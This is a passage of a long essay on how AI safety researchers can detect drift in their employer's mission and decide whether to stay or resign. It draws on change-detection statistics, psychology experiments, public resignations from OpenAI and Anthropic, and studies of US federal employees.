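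Resetting the score keeps earlier good months from masking a recent change. Suppose the employee had first seen ten reassuring months, each with a ratio of 0.8. Without the reset, the score would have fallen to about 0.11, and the three worrying signs would have raised it only to about 1.9. Those ten months are much weaker evidence of what a new chief executive did in the eleventh than of what happened during the ten months themselves.

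Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with simulated data in which the average shifts after 500 observations by too little to see on a graph. With one threshold, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations late. A lower threshold would have been faster but would have given a false alarm at observation 112. If the observations were daily, that delay would be two months. For an employee who gets one useful sign a month, it would be five years, longer than the four-year vesting schedule in the earlier example. Signs at work are often less subtle than the simulated shift, but they are much rarer than machine readings.

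The theory also gives a rough idea of what caution costs. When false alarms are rare, the average delay under CUSUM is approximately

delay ≈ log(average time between false alarms) ÷ average log of the likelihood ratio after a change.

Suppose that after a change, each month's evidence typically multiplies the odds that the job's purpose has changed by 1.5. An employee who accepts one false alarm every ten years would detect the change after about 12 months. Making false alarms ten times rarer would lengthen the delay to about 17 or 18 months. Better evidence has a larger effect. If each month's evidence multiplied the odds by 2.25 instead, the delay would halve to about 6 months. Finding out how executives used the last test result may therefore be more useful than collecting another ten hints from company emails.

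A safety researcher has no record of a normal year at an AI company to match a factory engineer's measurements of normal output, but some of the engineer's method still applies. Keeping a dated, private list of signs, without confidential details, makes it harder to forget the small ones or revise them later. The employee can also require stronger evidence for some actions than for others. Weak evidence is enough to ask a manager why the team has stopped publishing, since the question usually does little harm if the worry turns out to be wrong. Resigning needs stronger evidence because it is much harder to reverse.

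### How well people detect change

People detect change rather badly even when they have all the relevant numbers. In an experiment in *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), 240 students watched a computer draw red and blue balls, at first from a mostly red bin. The computer might switch once, at an unknown point, to a mostly blue bin. The students knew the mix of colors in each bin and the probability of a switch in each period. After every ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

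The right answer depended greatly on those background facts. Two blue balls in a row implied only a 17% chance of a switch if the bins were similar and switches were rare, but more than 90% if the bins were very different and switches were common. The students paid too much attention to the balls and too little to the system that produced them. They tended to overreact to weak signs in stable conditions and underreact to strong signs in unstable ones, as Massey and Wu had found twenty years earlier in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. Practice over 20 rounds, with feedback after each, helped only modestly.

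If safety staff behave like the students, they will overreact to a new team name at a stable institute and underreact to a formally withdrawn commitment at a company that reorganises every few months. The experiment probably overstates how well staff would judge such signs, because the students were told how informative each sign was and were shown the right answer afterwards, and employees are not. But employees can discuss the evidence with colleagues and ask for more, which the students couldn't do.

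### Why insiders may notice late

The psychological evidence that people fail to notice change in small steps is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009) reported that people were more willing to accept others' unethical behaviour when it worsened gradually. But Bazerman later took part in a direct replication that did not confirm the result, and in 2025 he wrote on the website Many Co-Authors that he no longer stood by the paper's claims.

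Studies disagree about whether people's own dishonesty grows gradually. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which 73 students earned money for each maths problem they solved. Cheating roughly doubled when the payment rose in small steps instead of jumping from nothing to $2.50. Jacobs's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* reports on four other experiments that found evidence against a gradual slide into corruption. All these studies were about misconduct, which a change of purpose usually doesn't involve, so they give an employee little reason to think that small steps are especially likely to dull people's reactions.

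Small steps can hide a change in purpose because each one has a plausible innocent cause and is too small for a sensible person to object to. An employee who considers each memo separately and then forgets it may never object, however alert and honest they are. A basic Shewhart chart can be slow to detect a small, lasting shift for a similar reason, because it tests each measurement separately.

Secrecy between teams has a similar effect, because it divides the evidence among people who can't combine it. Suppose that, in the invented example, each of the three worrying signs is seen by a different employee, and that each employee starts at 20%. The one who knows only about the renaming reaches 27%, the one who knows about the reporting line reaches 43%, and the one whose paper is blocked reaches 50%. If they combined their evidence, they would reach 82%. Employees may also share less with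 each other if they think they could be fired for it. In autumn 2026, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentioned reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, but a cautious colleague might respond by discussing less than the rules allow.

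A financial stake gives staff a reason to prefer the innocent explanation. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people examine an unwelcome conclusion more critically than a welcome one, often without knowing it. An employee who owns a lot of company shares might honestly accept a manager's comforting answer about a reorganisation and stop asking questions.

The best comparison comes from the American housing bubble. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) traced the personal home purchases of mid-level managers who traded or issued mortgage-backed securities. If these managers had known that a crash was coming, they should at least have avoided buying more property. Instead they increased their exposure between 2004 and 2006, often by buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones. Their homes performed worse as investments than those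 of stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and lawyers who didn't specialise in property.

These managers had risked their own money, so they had probably convinced themselves rather than just hidden their doubts to protect a bonus. The people closest to a problem may therefore not be the first to see it. But Cheng and colleagues did not show that a financial stake caused the optimism. They could not rule out that some managers had hedged their exposure elsewhere, or that even good reasoning could not have identified the bubble at the time. Owning shares also doesn't stop everyone from seeing problems, as Todor Markov's declaration against OpenAI showed, though Markov made it only after leaving.

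New colleagues may not notice that the purpose has changed because they never saw the earlier one. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem in 1995, which he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so a long decline looked small to all of them. Similarly, staff who have only known a team that checks products before launch may assume that this was always its purpose. The comparison works less well for written promises, because a new employee can look up an old safety framework much more easily than a young scientist can find out how many fish there were in 1950.

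Fast growth makes the problem worse. If a team doubles in size every year, after three years only one member in eight will have been there at the start, even if nobody has left. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety staff in 2026, wrote that he was "among the longest-tenured employees" after three and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny. Few people on such a team can object from memory when its purpose changes, and an employer that wants to keep the original purpose would have to explain it to almost everyone. The newcomers may also be right to like the new work, since they joined to do it and, as they understand the agreement, the employer has kept its word.

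### Why insiders may see drift where there is none

Standards can also move in the opposite direction. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked people to pick out examples of something and then made the examples rarer. Participants began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rare, and to judge innocuous requests unethical as unethical ones became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect and paid them to resist it.

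A safety team could make the same mistake after a period of success. Suppose executives used to overrule the team every month on serious matters and now do so twice a year on minor ones. A team that still expects betrayals may treat a shortened meeting as one. But the experiments asked for quick judgments with only a payment at stake, while a team has weeks to discuss a decision and can look up how it judged a similar one two years earlier. The effect also occurs only when problems have become rarer, so an employee would need to establish that they have before using it to dismiss a colleague's complaint.

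Motivated reasoning can produce false alarms too. Someone who has lost a promotion, or already wants to join a competitor, may be more comfortable believing that the company has abandoned its mission. Former employees who publicly criticised a company have a reason to keep finding fault with it, just as those who stayed have a reason to trust it. These motives alone don't show that either group is wrong, so a colleague who hears such a complaint should still ask what happened and who else saw it.

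Employees can also misremember the original purpose. After a few years, they may remember a recruiter's enthusiastic remark about publishing everything as a promise. Staff who learn about their own company from the news can also be misled, because headlines often make a reorganisation sound more final than it was. The job description, the first year's research plan and the old published policies are better evidence than memory or news coverage.

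Little systematic evidence exists on how often safety staff make either kind of mistake. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has designed an anonymous survey for employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It plans to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders could answer. If several members of the same team replied, a survey like this could show whether they agreed about what their employer had changed.

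## Who left, who stayed, and what reasons did they give?

Most safety staff never explain in public why they stay or leave, so outsiders depend on the few who do. The table covers seven people who left OpenAI or Anthropic between October 2024 and September 2026. The last column gives a judgment only about mission drift, because a resignation can be a serious warning about AI without showing that the employer changed the purpose of anyone's job.

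| Who left | Trigger | Kind of reason | Next step | Evidence of mission drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness (October 2024) | Limits on publishing and a wish for independence | The work had become harder to do, and another place was better | Founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies | Some |
| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI policy researcher (November 2024) | The break-up of the AGI Readiness team | The work was no longer possible there | Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the welfare of AI systems | Yes |
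| Steven Adler, OpenAI safety researcher (November 2024) | Alarm at the pace of AI development | The whole race was wrong | Independent writing on AI safety | No |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI research scientist (February 2026) | Advertisements in ChatGPT | The employer's direction was wrong | A fellowship at Harvard | Some |
| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic (February 2026) | A sense that his work there was complete | Another place was better | Writing, and perhaps a poetry degree | Very little |
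| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist (July 2026) | Left five months after OpenAI disbanded his team | Unclear | Unclear | The disbanding is, but the departure adds little |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic researcher (September 2026) | Competition to build superintelligence | The whole race was wrong | Left the industry | No |

### The end of AGI Readiness

Brundage's team studied how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that neither was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He had worked there for more than six years and described advising its executives and board as essentially his dream job.

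He gave several reasons for leaving and found it hard to say which mattered most. So many people now reviewed OpenAI's publications that he struggled to publish on all the topics he cared about. He also thought the public was right to question policy ideas from the industry. And he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do.

Of these, only the limits on publishing suggest a change in the job. Brundage thought a company could reasonably have some limits and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him. Fortune pointed out that he was not the first to run into trouble over publishing. Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

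What happened to the rest of Brundage's team is better evidence of drift than his reasons for leaving. OpenAI kept the economic researchers together but moved the others to various teams. Brundage worked with Achiam to transfer some projects to the mission alignment team that Achiam was then building. OpenAI disbanded that team too, in February 2026, about sixteen months after it broke up Brundage's.

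Campbell had worked closely with Brundage and left about a month after him. In a farewell message, Campbell told colleagues that some of the past year's changes and the loss of so many people who shaped OpenAI's culture had been unsettling. With Brundage gone and the team dissolved, Campbell thought it would be easier to pursue the mission from outside. Of the seven departures, this one fits the subject best, because OpenAI was finding new places for the team's members and Campbell could presumably have kept a job there, but without a team dedicated to the work that had made the job worthwhile.

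The sequence of events doesn't show whether Achiam left for similar reasons. He led a team, lost it, became chief futurist and left within five months, but the same could have happened if he had enjoyed the new role and then received a better offer.

### Advertisements and a farewell letter

Hitzig resigned on 9 February 2026 and explained why in The New York Times two days later. She had spent two years at OpenAI guiding safety policies and helping shape how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She worried that advertising would give OpenAI a financial reason to exploit what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs when they thought it had no hidden agenda. She did not think advertisements were bad in themselves, since models are expensive to run.

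Altman defended the advertisements as a way to offer better models to people who can't afford a subscription. Hitzig called this a false choice. She argued that OpenAI could use profits from some customers to subsidise others, accept binding outside oversight, or put users' data under a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to serve them.

OpenAI had changed direction. Tangermann recalled in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that two years earlier Altman had called advertising a "last resort", which left it open as an option. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's published principles, but she feared that later ones would not, because the company was creating strong incentives to override its own rules. Her resignation is therefore evidence of a new commercial pressure, which might in time change the purpose of safety researchers' jobs. For example, advising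 on how a chatbot should treat lonely users is harder if the company earns more the longer they keep talking.

Zoë Hitzig had doubts at least several weeks before she left OpenAI. In The Intelligence Horizon podcast's *Zoë Hitzig Left OpenAI. Here’s What She Told Us Weeks Before*, she discussed where the incentives of AI companies and their users diverge. The podcast listed her as both an OpenAI scientist and a junior fellow at Harvard, and the Berkman Klein Center still lists the fellowship. Having another position probably made resigning easier, though it doesn't weaken her argument.

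Sharma left Anthropic on the day Hitzig resigned, and journalists quickly linked their departures. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) grouped them with two xAI co-founders who had left that week, as people warning about safety, ethics and speed. Sharma's letter, which he republished as *Why I Left Anthropic*, is much less specific. He wrote that he had achieved what he wanted in his two years there, including developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and writing one of the first safety cases for an AI system. He warned that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one.

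In the one passage of his letter that bears on mission drift, Sharma wrote that Anthropic constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", though he said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society. He gave no example. He had set out his views in two internal documents, one about strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability, but a confidentiality agreement prevented him from sharing them. Later that month Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, but nothing in the letter supports the idea that the documents concerned something similar.

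### Objections to the race itself

Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and left in mid-November 2024, about ten weeks before he announced his departure. Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that he called the race towards artificial general intelligence a "very risky gamble". He argued that even a laboratory that wanted to develop the technology responsibly could come under pressure from competitors that cut corners. This objection applies to every company in the race, including one that has kept all its promises to its staff.

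Coxon's objection was similar, but it reached far more people. On 8 September 2026 he announced in a series of seven posts that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". In his view, many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

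Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and did not have a safety role, though news coverage often treated him as a safety whistleblower. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) quoted him as calling the company "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI.

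He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners in overseeing its models, even if it had not done so yet. That may well be right, but Anthropic was already racing when he joined. Critics who think the company drifted have a better example in the commitments it dropped in February, before he arrived.

### How long people waited

Few of the seven said when their doubts began. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024, gave the clearest account. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that his concerns about the company's culture began before November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then lost most of its own members. So he stayed for at least five months after he started to worry. He did not regret joining, but wished he had left earlier.

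Kokotajlo also said OpenAI had broken with the plan he thought he had joined. In 2022, as he understood it, OpenAI and others planned to evaluate long-term risks, agree voluntary limits and offer these as a template for regulation. He called OpenAI's opposition to a Californian safety bill in 2024 "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. OpenAI replied to his wider criticisms that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo and a colleague wrote to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith, though a company can support regulation in general and still dislike a particular bill.

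### How many left

The best-known count is still Kokotajlo's estimate that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence fell from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. That is a loss of roughly 47%, most of it within eight months. In May 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that OpenAI kept 67% of its staff for two years after hiring them, compared with 80% at Anthropic and 78% at Google DeepMind. If OpenAI normally lost about a third of its new staff in two years, the safety group shrank unusually fast.

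The comparison is rough because SignalFire looked at whole companies, while Kokotajlo counted a small group that he had left four months earlier. He could not say why everyone had left, but he suspected that many shared his reasons. John Schulman, one of those who left, went to Anthropic to do alignment research, which suggests that at least some of the lost safety work continued elsewhere.

Tech Brew (2026) reported in February that half of xAI's founding members had left. This figure has limited relevance here because most of the founders did not have safety roles, and people leave young companies for many reasons. No public data show what share of safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the government institutes left after their work changed.

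Public resignations are a poor guide to what share of people left because their job's purpose changed, since people with a grievance have more reason to publish a letter. Suppose 100 people leave in a year, 20 because the purpose of their job changed and 80 for pay, family or a better offer. If half of the first group and one in twenty of the second explain their reasons publicly, readers will see 14 statements. Ten of these, or about 70%, will come from people who left because of the change, although they made up only 20% of the departures. Newspapers then select the most dramatic statements.

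Departure letters can also understate disagreement, because someone who wants a good reference or fears a legal dispute may just thank everyone and mention a new opportunity. The letters also leave out people who stayed, including any who noticed the same change and thought it was an improvement. After OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, Goldman reported, some of its members moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. If the work was similar, they had no reason to write a letter about the change.

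Many more people have objected without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

### The people who agreed with Coxon and stayed

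The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the rest of his reply, in which he said he believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

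Hubinger agreed about the danger but did not adopt Coxon's view that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Queally (2026) also quoted an Anthropic employee as saying that present models posed a low risk and that the worry was superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether to stay.

Hubinger's job may explain part of the difference. On the forum LessWrong, where he posts as evhub, he once wrote that a core responsibility of his team was finding places where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake. He invited criticism from anyone, and said he had already heard the suggestion that Anthropic shut down. A researcher with that job can think the company is in serious danger of failing and see this as a reason to keep working. Coxon worked on making the models more capable, so the same belief gave him a reason to stop.

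Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, also backed parts of the warning in a personal capacity. He wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors.

The fullest defence of working inside an AI company comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future in the double digits and said that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He thought a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try to build superintelligence yet. He took the job because he thought that, in the world as it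 is, the AI industry would be worse without Anthropic, and that he was unusually well suited to the role.

Carlsmith was not sure he had made the right decision. He thought that if he left, it would most likely be for better work elsewhere. An outsider who saw only the departure might count it as a protest.

### What can one employee change?

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024), by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, treats the choice as difficult. It recommends considering roles that directly reduce catastrophic risks, because the companies have better models, more computing power and strong colleagues. It advises most readers to avoid the other roles, which mainly speed up AI, unless they trust the company highly. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, so readers may want to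 give its reasoning more weight than its conclusion.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, rejects this advice. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, she accepted that joining an AI company made some sense when the companies were small. But she argued that once ChatGPT had shown how valuable the product was, one employee had no chance of influencing a company of a thousand people with investors and a race to win. She cited OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams as proof that those teams were expendable.

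Elmore's argument works best against people who hope to change a company's strategy. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, saying that influencing the culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job. Leike co-led a team that was publicly promised computing power, and still could not get enough of it. The argument is weaker against technical work, because a researcher who builds a better filter for biological weapons does not have to persuade the company to change its strategy. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, so employees sometimes influence even expensive decisions.

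One problem with technical safety work is that it can make AI more useful as well as safer. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model how to behave. It helped developers control their models, but it arguably also sped up the whole field. A safety researcher deciding whether to keep a job therefore has to ask who benefits most from the results.

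The disagreement is also about whether governments can stop dangerous AI. Elmore thinks they can coordinate to do so, as they have with nuclear treaties, and that the alignment problem can't be solved in time. If she is right, safety research inside a laboratory achieves little, and keeping quiet to protect one's access has a serious downside. One of her critics replied that a pause would be harder than any past treaty because AI is so valuable to the economy. Carlsmith also supports restraint, but thinks technical progress is necessary too, partly because a pause only gives people time to do the research.

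### Who would fill the post?

People who stay sometimes argue that their replacement would care less about safety. This justifies staying only to the extent that the replacement would do worse work or take time to arrive. Suppose a tester finds 12 serious faults a year, a replacement would find 9, and the post would be empty for three months. The replacement would find 6.75 faults in the first year, so if the tester stays, 5.25 more are found that year and 3 more each year after. That is still valuable, but much less than the 12 a year the tester might claim.

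People can use the same argument to excuse harmful work, by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours doesn't find this convincing, because companies hire the person they expect to do the job best, so a replacement would probably do less harm. High salaries also suggest that good staff are scarce. Elmore thinks replacing safety staff would change almost nothing, because the companies follow their own agenda whoever has the jobs. If so, it is hard to see how safety staff could put much direct pressure on the companies by leaving, and the benefit would have to come from what they did afterwards.

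Replacement matters more when a job's purpose is already changing, because the employer might leave the post empty or fill it with someone who is happy with the new purpose. Each departure then makes the next change easier, since fewer people remember the old arrangement or want it back. Campbell mentioned the loss of people who had shaped OpenAI's culture, whose own decisions to leave were presumably reasonable. This is a good argument for staying only as long as the remaining staff can still affect something, rather than just remember how things used to be.

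### Lending a good name

A respected safety researcher also gives an employer credibility, even unintentionally. Elmore believes safety teams helped persuade many people that OpenAI and Anthropic were on their side. Someone who stays after the work has changed may do more harm in this way than someone who never joined, because outsiders will assume the team is still doing its old job.

Carlsmith tried to limit the effect by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic before he started. He wrote that he would not feel obliged to defend the company, and criticised its past use of secret agreements that stopped former staff from disparaging it. The disclosure will help people who read the long essay and its footnotes, but most people will hear only that Anthropic hired a philosopher who worries about extinction, which sounds fairly reassuring.

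Hubinger's reply to Coxon was harder to use as an advertisement. When a company's own head of alignment science says it has no plan for superintelligence, customers and investors learn something the company would not have put in a press release. But this can also help the company, since an employer that tolerates such a statement looks more trustworthy than one that forbids it. It probably is more trustworthy about letting employees speak, though that is separate from what Anthropic does about the missing plan.

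Elmore also argues that working for a laboratory keeps people quiet, through legal agreements, loyalty to friends or the hope of being hired again. One reply is that a job there gives people expertise and an audience they would not otherwise have. Both effects are real. Brundage expected policymakers to take his warnings more seriously once he left, because people often dismiss such warnings as hype when they come from the industry. But he also expected to lose access to some information about the most advanced systems.

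### What a public exit achieves

paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post written five days after the resignation, put the audience for Coxon's posts at 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had received in 2024. Leike had been far more senior and had led a safety team, so rank does not explain the difference. As Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed, others had already said much the same thing as Coxon.

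By September 2026 models had attacked real companies, which made the warning easier to believe. Coxon also had support from people who still worked at Anthropic, while most earlier critics had spoken alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Hubinger and Marks could confirm the mood inside the company only because they had stayed. Exit and voice strengthened each other here, although Hirschman treated them mostly as alternatives. Few people would have asked Hubinger for his estimate if Coxon had not left. Had Hubinger not replied, Anthropic could have described Coxon as a recent hire who did not work on safety.

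Coxon's appeal reached a large audience but had limited practical results. Queally reported that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for a US Senate seat in Michigan, responded by calling how to change the laboratories' incentives a defining political question. Amodei published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. An article in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had left the public anxious and unsure what to do. That is a little unfair, because he had called for agreements between American laboratories to control the pace and said that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Anthropic has also said it favours legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate. But Coxon addressed his request for action to laboratory researchers, and ordinary readers could do little with it.

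An employee can resign only once, and most resignations get no attention. A tester who leaves over a narrower matter, such as a team that may no longer publish, cannot expect the audience Coxon had. The tester might have more effect by explaining the change to a regulator or board member who can reverse it. A public resignation is most useful when it reveals a specific fact that outsiders can check. Hitzig's did this better than Sharma's, because anyone can watch whether OpenAI's later advertisements follow its original principles.

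### Getting used to it

Elmore's most personal charge is that people inside the companies have been "frogboiled", meaning they have adjusted so gradually that they accept what they would once have refused. Kokotajlo made a similar point more mildly. He thought that the majority view and everyone's incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company, so he was not surprised that each company concluded it should win the race.

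Elmore's critics replied that corruption is not inevitable and that the claim did not match what they had seen. The cases of Hubinger and Marks support the critics, since neither has come to believe that AI is safe after years at Anthropic. But people can keep their beliefs and still get used to acting against them. Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority, and the most senior people are also the ones who decide to keep building. They may have good reasons, as Carlsmith argues, but it is hard to tell from outside whether someone has good reasons or has merely grown comfortable.

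People cannot easily tell by introspection whether owning shares affects their judgment. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, a reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in a company whose models he might need to call unsafe. An Anthropic employee answered that owning shares had little effect on their own decisions, and that friends and colleagues distort people's views far more. Another reader pointed out that not noticing an influence is poor evidence that it is absent. The employee agreed that this was a risk.

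Both sides recommend similar precautions. A commenter who took Elmore's objection seriously suggested living well below the salary, keeping friends outside the company and publicly committing to conditions for leaving. 80,000 Hours gives much the same advice, and adds that employees should notice and act if their employer changes their role so that it no longer has the effect they wanted. It had heard of companies encouraging people who applied for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles, so a job's purpose can start to change before the person starts work. The alternatives it suggests include the British and American government institutes, whose remits also changed in 2025.

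A condition for leaving is most useful if the employee can tell when the employer has broken it. "I will leave if the company stops caring about safety" is almost useless, because the employee will always be able to find some evidence that the company cares. Carlsmith negotiated more definite terms with Anthropic. He needs its approval only for writing about his work there, and may publish anything else if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. A tester could set a similar condition about access to models before release, or about how many bad results executives may ignore without explaining why.

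## What does research on other workforces show?

US federal employment records help show what most employees do when the purpose of their work changes, which seven public departures can't. The government's priorities change on a known date whenever a new president takes office, most career staff stay on, and the records cover millions of them. Researchers have used these records to measure who leaves and how well the others work. Experiments and studies of doctors help to explain why.

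### Who leaves after a change of president

Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, followed about 3.5 million civilian employees outside the defence departments between 1988 and 2011. They excluded political appointees, who normally leave with the president who chose them, and compared departures in a president's first year with those in other years, adjusting for age, occupation, agency, length of service and local unemployment.

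Among the roughly 7,000 senior career executives, who work just below the appointees, the annual departure rate rose from 7.7% to 9.3%, or about 110 more departures a year. Departure rates barely changed at lower levels. Supervisors were 0.2 percentage points more likely to leave, and the workforce as a whole was very slightly less likely to. Staff just below the senior executives also tended to stay, perhaps because they hoped to be promoted into the empty posts.

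Departures rose further where the president was likely to disagree with an agency's mission. Experts had rated each agency as liberal, conservative or neither, and Bolton and colleagues counted a liberal agency under a Republican president, or a conservative one under a Democrat, as mismatched. In the third year of a presidency, a mismatch raised departures among senior executives by 1.7 percentage points. Most senior executives stayed even in the worst case, which combined a new president, a mismatched agency and a subject the president rarely mentioned. An estimated 25.9% left over three years in that case, only about six percentage points more than the 19.8% who left in the most favourable case.

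The main weakness is that the ratings describe agencies rather than individual employees. A conservative at a liberal agency counts as mismatched under a Republican president, even though they might have welcomed that president, so the results probably understate the effect of real disagreement.

A simple model in the paper helps to explain why seniority matters. An official cares about pay and about how far the agency's policy is from the one they would choose. The agency's policy is a weighted average of what the official wants and what the president wants, so

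policy loss = (1 − influence)² × (gap between official and president)²,

where influence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the gap is 2. An official with an influence of 0.5 has a loss of 1 while they stay. If they leave, they still care about the policy but can no longer affect it, so the loss rises to 4. If the new appointees shut the official out of decisions, the loss is 4 either way and only pay is left to decide the matter. In this model, disagreement alone can be a reason to stay, and people go when they lose their influence. Junior staff had little influence to lose.

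### What happens to the work of those who stay

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) linked federal personnel records to voter registrations to identify individual employees' political affiliations. Between 1997 and 2019, the share of Democrats among career staff hardly changed when the presidency changed hands. As a result, many officials worked for a president from the other party.

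Spenkuch and colleagues studied the performance of 15,187 procurement officers, who buy services and building work for the government and handled about 1.08 million contracts between 2004 and 2019. The researchers compared each officer's contracts under a president of their own party with those under a president of the other party. This rules out, say, Democrats being better at the job as an explanation for any difference.

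When the officer and the president were from different parties, cost overruns were higher by about 1% of the contract's initial value, an increase of about 6% over the average overrun of 18.6%. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. It was concentrated in contracts of $25,000 or more, where overruns were 1.8 percentage points higher. In cheaper contracts, it was too small to distinguish from zero. The mismatch also came with more delay on longer contracts, by about 4% of the average.

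On a $100,000 contract, the extra cost would be about $1,800. Overruns on contracts above $25,000 averaged 28%, so no manager could have noticed an extra $1,800 in a single purchase or blamed the officer for it.

The officers had as many contracts as before, of similar difficulty, and their promotion prospects had not changed. Spenkuch and colleagues think morale is the most likely explanation. In 5.6 million responses to a government survey, staff from groups that lean Democratic reported more effort and a stronger belief in their agency's mission under Democratic presidents. The survey did not ask about party, so the researchers estimated it from each person's sex, minority status and department. Managers may also have contributed, since staff who shared the president's party reported more useful feedback from their supervisors.

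The study's main weakness is that it uses political party as a rough substitute for purpose. An officer who buys cleaning services does much the same job under any president. If even that officer's work gets slightly worse, the effect could be larger for someone whose subject has changed, but the study can't show this.

### Paying people to work for a cause they oppose

For *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2013) recruited 207 American college students during the 2012 presidential election and randomly assigned each to stuff envelopes for either Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign. The students had 15 minutes and received $20 whether or not they produced anything. Some also received a bonus of 50 cents or a dollar for each finished letter.

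| Average letters finished | $20 only | $20 plus bonus | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working for their own side | 14.65 | 16.57 | 13% |
| Working for the other side | 6.33 | 11.75 | 86% |

Across both kinds of pay, students working for their own side finished 72% more letters than students working for the other side. Most of the gap came from students who produced no letters. Depending on their pay, between 25% and 45% of those working for the other side produced none, compared with one student working for their own side. Among students who finished at least one letter, those working for their own side produced only 19% more.

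Bonuses helped, but perhaps less than the paper's summary suggests. Carpenter and Gong estimate that a bonus can make up more than two-thirds of the output lost to a bad match, but this compares students who opposed the cause and had a bonus with students who supported it and had none. If an employer pays everyone the bonus, the gap between opponents and supporters falls from 8.3 letters to 4.8, or by about 42%.

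Opposition also affected output more than enthusiasm did. Compared with students who cared little about either candidate, supporters finished roughly a quarter more letters and opponents 43% fewer. But students one step away from their assigned candidate on a seven-point political scale worked about as hard as those who agreed completely, while students four steps away finished about seven fewer letters. An employer that changes a team's purpose slightly may therefore see no change in effort.

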